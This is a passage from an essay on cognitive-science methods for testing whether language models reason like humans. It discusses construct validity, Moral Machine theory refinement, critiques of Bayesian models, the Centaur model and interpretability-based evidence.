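A related criticism concerns *construct validity*, the accumulated evidence that a score measures the psychological property it is meant to measure. Lin cites a strict version, which requires that the property exist in whoever takes the test and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Evidence that a questionnaire measures anxiety in people does not carry over to a language model, because the model may produce the same answers for other reasons.

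Lin describes a case in which Llama 2 70B did better than both people and GPT-4 on a difficult test of recognising social blunders. The correct answer was that the speaker had not known something important. The model tended to give this answer about characters in general, and it did not adjust when researchers added stories implying that the character did know. This bias produced correct answers on the original items, so it looked like social understanding.

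Comparing answers can also make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-4 gave noncommittal answers when asked whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked which possibility was more likely. A researcher who used only the direct question would have mistaken caution for a failure to understand other minds.

Correlations between tasks are another kind of evidence. If several tasks measure the same ability, someone who does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five traditional groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. They then tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on a given task, after accounting for its general performance. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by 3%, but about 15% of all possible random groupings did at least as well.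 The traditional groups may therefore not correspond to separate abilities in language models. The human comparison was too uncertain to show that people differ from models in this respect.

In the number game, a high rate of yes answers to powers of two after {16, 8, 2, 64} might reflect a preference for small hypotheses, or only familiarity with that sequence. Sets from rules that textbooks rarely mention could separate the two. If the cause is a preference for small hypotheses, the rate of yes answers to numbers that fit the rule should still rise as the number of examples grows.

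### What prediction contributes

Accurate prediction is still useful despite these criticisms. If a model predicts people's answers better than a theory does, the data must contain regularities that the theory misses. The theory's supporters then have to explain those regularities, even if the model's process is nothing like a person's.

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed a method using about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should save. Their initial theory gave each type of person or animal a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted penalties if saving a side required swerving or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, compared with 76.8% for a neural network.

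In a large dataset, many of a theory's largest errors are noise, which makes it harder to improve the theory by examining them. In the Moral Machine data, one theory's largest error was on a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. Only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans in 44 similar dilemmas, so the error was probably in the data rather than the theory.

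Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the theory with the neural network's predictions instead of with the raw data. With enough data, the network's errors are smaller than the noise in the raw data, so its disagreements with the theory show more reliably what the theory lacks. The largest disagreements involved choices between humans and animals. The theory sometimes predicted that people would save a law-abiding animal over a human who was crossing illegally, but most people saved the human. The researchers added a rule for such cases and repeated the process. After four rounds, the theory also predicted 76.8% of decisions, and every part of it was still readable.

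The process also suggested new effects, which the researchers tested in three preregistered experiments. The improved theory needed an exception for criminals, whom people seemed to value less than other humans when the alternative was an animal. Participants saved criminals over dogs significantly less often than they saved other humans in all 18 comparisons. The researchers also predicted that people would excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three of the four differences they expected were significant, but so was one of the eight comparisons where they expected no significant difference.

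The neural network helped produce these discoveries without being a theory of moral judgement. Binz and colleagues used Centaur in a similar way to improve their formal model of product choices. This use requires accurate predictions, but not a human-like process. *Not Even Wrong* criticises the Centaur project but also credits it with a valuable shared dataset.

Mismatches are often more informative than matches. If a theory makes a definite prediction and people reliably do something else, the theory is wrong or incomplete. Similarly, o1-mini did not generalise from a single number, which counts against the claim that it answers as people do, unless the wording or readout caused this. A perfect match would not have distinguished between weighing, picking and thresholds.

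### Bayesian models under the same standard

Tenenbaum's Bayesian model also gained support by matching people's answers, so the same objections apply to it. In 2011, the psychologists Jones and Love criticised "Bayesian Fundamentalism", their term for explaining behaviour as rational inference with little attention to mental processes. According to the commentary *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), one of their central claims was that such explanations are not constrained by data. The commentary sketches a proof that any behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if researchers can freely choose the prior, the likelihood and the goals.

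The number game makes this easy to see. Suppose that after {16}, 60% of people accept 17 and 20% accept 87, which would be a strange result. A Bayesian model with three hypotheses can reproduce it exactly:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 16 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 16 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 16 and 17 | 0.44 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 16, 17 and 87 | 0.33 | 1/3 | 0.20 |

The probability that 17 belongs is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, and the probability that 87 belongs is 0.20. A similar list of hypotheses could reproduce any other pattern of answers to this set, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of human-like reasoning.

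Tenenbaum's model is far more constrained because it has a fixed list of hypotheses, only a few adjustable values, and the same prior for every set. It can therefore fail to match people's answers, as it does for {8, 80, 48}. Such failures make its successes more convincing because they show that the model can't fit every possible pattern of answers.

Supporters of Bayesian models rejected the accusation of fundamentalism. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that the field already studies mental processes and rigorously compares competing models. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011) accepts some of the criticisms but denies that Bayesian models reject mechanism, and asks that these models meet the same empirical standards as others. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) agrees that researchers should include process constraints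 but argues that they need the abstract analysis first.

The example of weighing and picking supports part of each position. Both processes lead to the Bayesian proportions, so the Bayesian model correctly describes the group's answers without identifying the steps behind them. It does, however, rule out every process that leads to other proportions. A language model that matched people on many unfamiliar sets would support a similarly limited claim that its answers depend on the examples in much the same way as people's do.

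### Evidence that could separate the processes

A match between a language model and people is stronger evidence of similar reasoning if it would be surprising had their processes differed. An example is an effect that researchers find in a model before anyone has looked for it in people, and then find in people too. The recently discovered preference for factors in the number game could have been tested this way. If a model had accepted 12 and 15 after seeing only 60, and researchers had then found the same preference in people, it would have been hard to attribute the match to published results. The effect can still have a different cause in the model, so the match is most informative when the main alternative explanations predict that the effect will not occur.

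Errors can reveal more than correct answers because different processes can reach the same right answer but tend to fail in different places. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* includes error patterns and response times in its criteria for this reason. It does not accept Binz and colleagues' timing evidence for Centaur, which was that people responded more slowly when Centaur's probabilities were more evenly spread over the options. Those probabilities describe which choices people make, and people generally take longer over uncertain choices. Any model that predicted the choices equally well would therefore predict the times equally well, whatever its process.

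Interventions test whether a model's answers change for the same reasons as people's. In the number game, a researcher could say that someone chose the examples for a reason unrelated to the concept, which should remove the advantage of hypotheses that contain few numbers. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would respond strongly to this. Navarro and colleagues detected no effect of a similar cover story on people in another task, so a strong response from a language model might be rational but unlike people's. Researchers therefore need to run the intervention on people before they test the model, or at least at the same time.

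An intervention can also change more than the researcher intends. Lin describes a study in which a model predicted whether customers would buy a product. When the price rose from $5 to $8, the model apparently treated competitors' prices as having changed too, and its predicted purchases initially increased with price. Lin recommends varying content and presentation independently, so that researchers can separate the effect of a price from the effect of its wording.

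The most direct evidence would come from the model's internal states. If a language model weighs several rules in the number game, its internal states after it sees the example 16 should represent those rules at once, with different strengths. One rule should dominate in each run if the model instead picks a single rule. To confirm that the model uses these states, a researcher would have to alter them and check how its answers change. Strengthening the representation of "even numbers" should make the model more willing to accept both 10 and 50, but not 17.

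*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tries to score internal similarity without such experiments. It lists four features that people are thought to use in the two-step task and finds that Centaur has only one, the ability to keep earlier events available. It finds that Centaur lacks the other three: a memory limit, learning from each reward, and explicit planning. The last two judgements rest on Centaur's general design. Centaur's parameters do not change during a task, but its internal states do change as it reads about each reward, and the design alone does not show whether those states contain something equivalent to a plan.

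Similarity to human brain activity does not by itself show human-like reasoning either. The same team showed language models an example, then asked them to write down predicted activity for 14 brain regions during the task. The predictions correlated with the human recordings at 0.86 to 0.93 on average, but the sizes of the values were wrong. The models may have largely copied the example, which could produce a high correlation because some regions are usually more active than others whatever a person is thinking.

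Comparing processes also requires evidence about the human one. Researchers cannot alter a rule inside a person's head as they can inside an open-weight model, but they can interfere with the person's reasoning in other ways. In the two-step task, people plan less when they have to hold other information in memory. The same method could help show whether people in the number game weigh several rules or pick one. Weighing requires keeping several rules in mind for every target, while picking requires only one, so an added memory task should disrupt weighing more.
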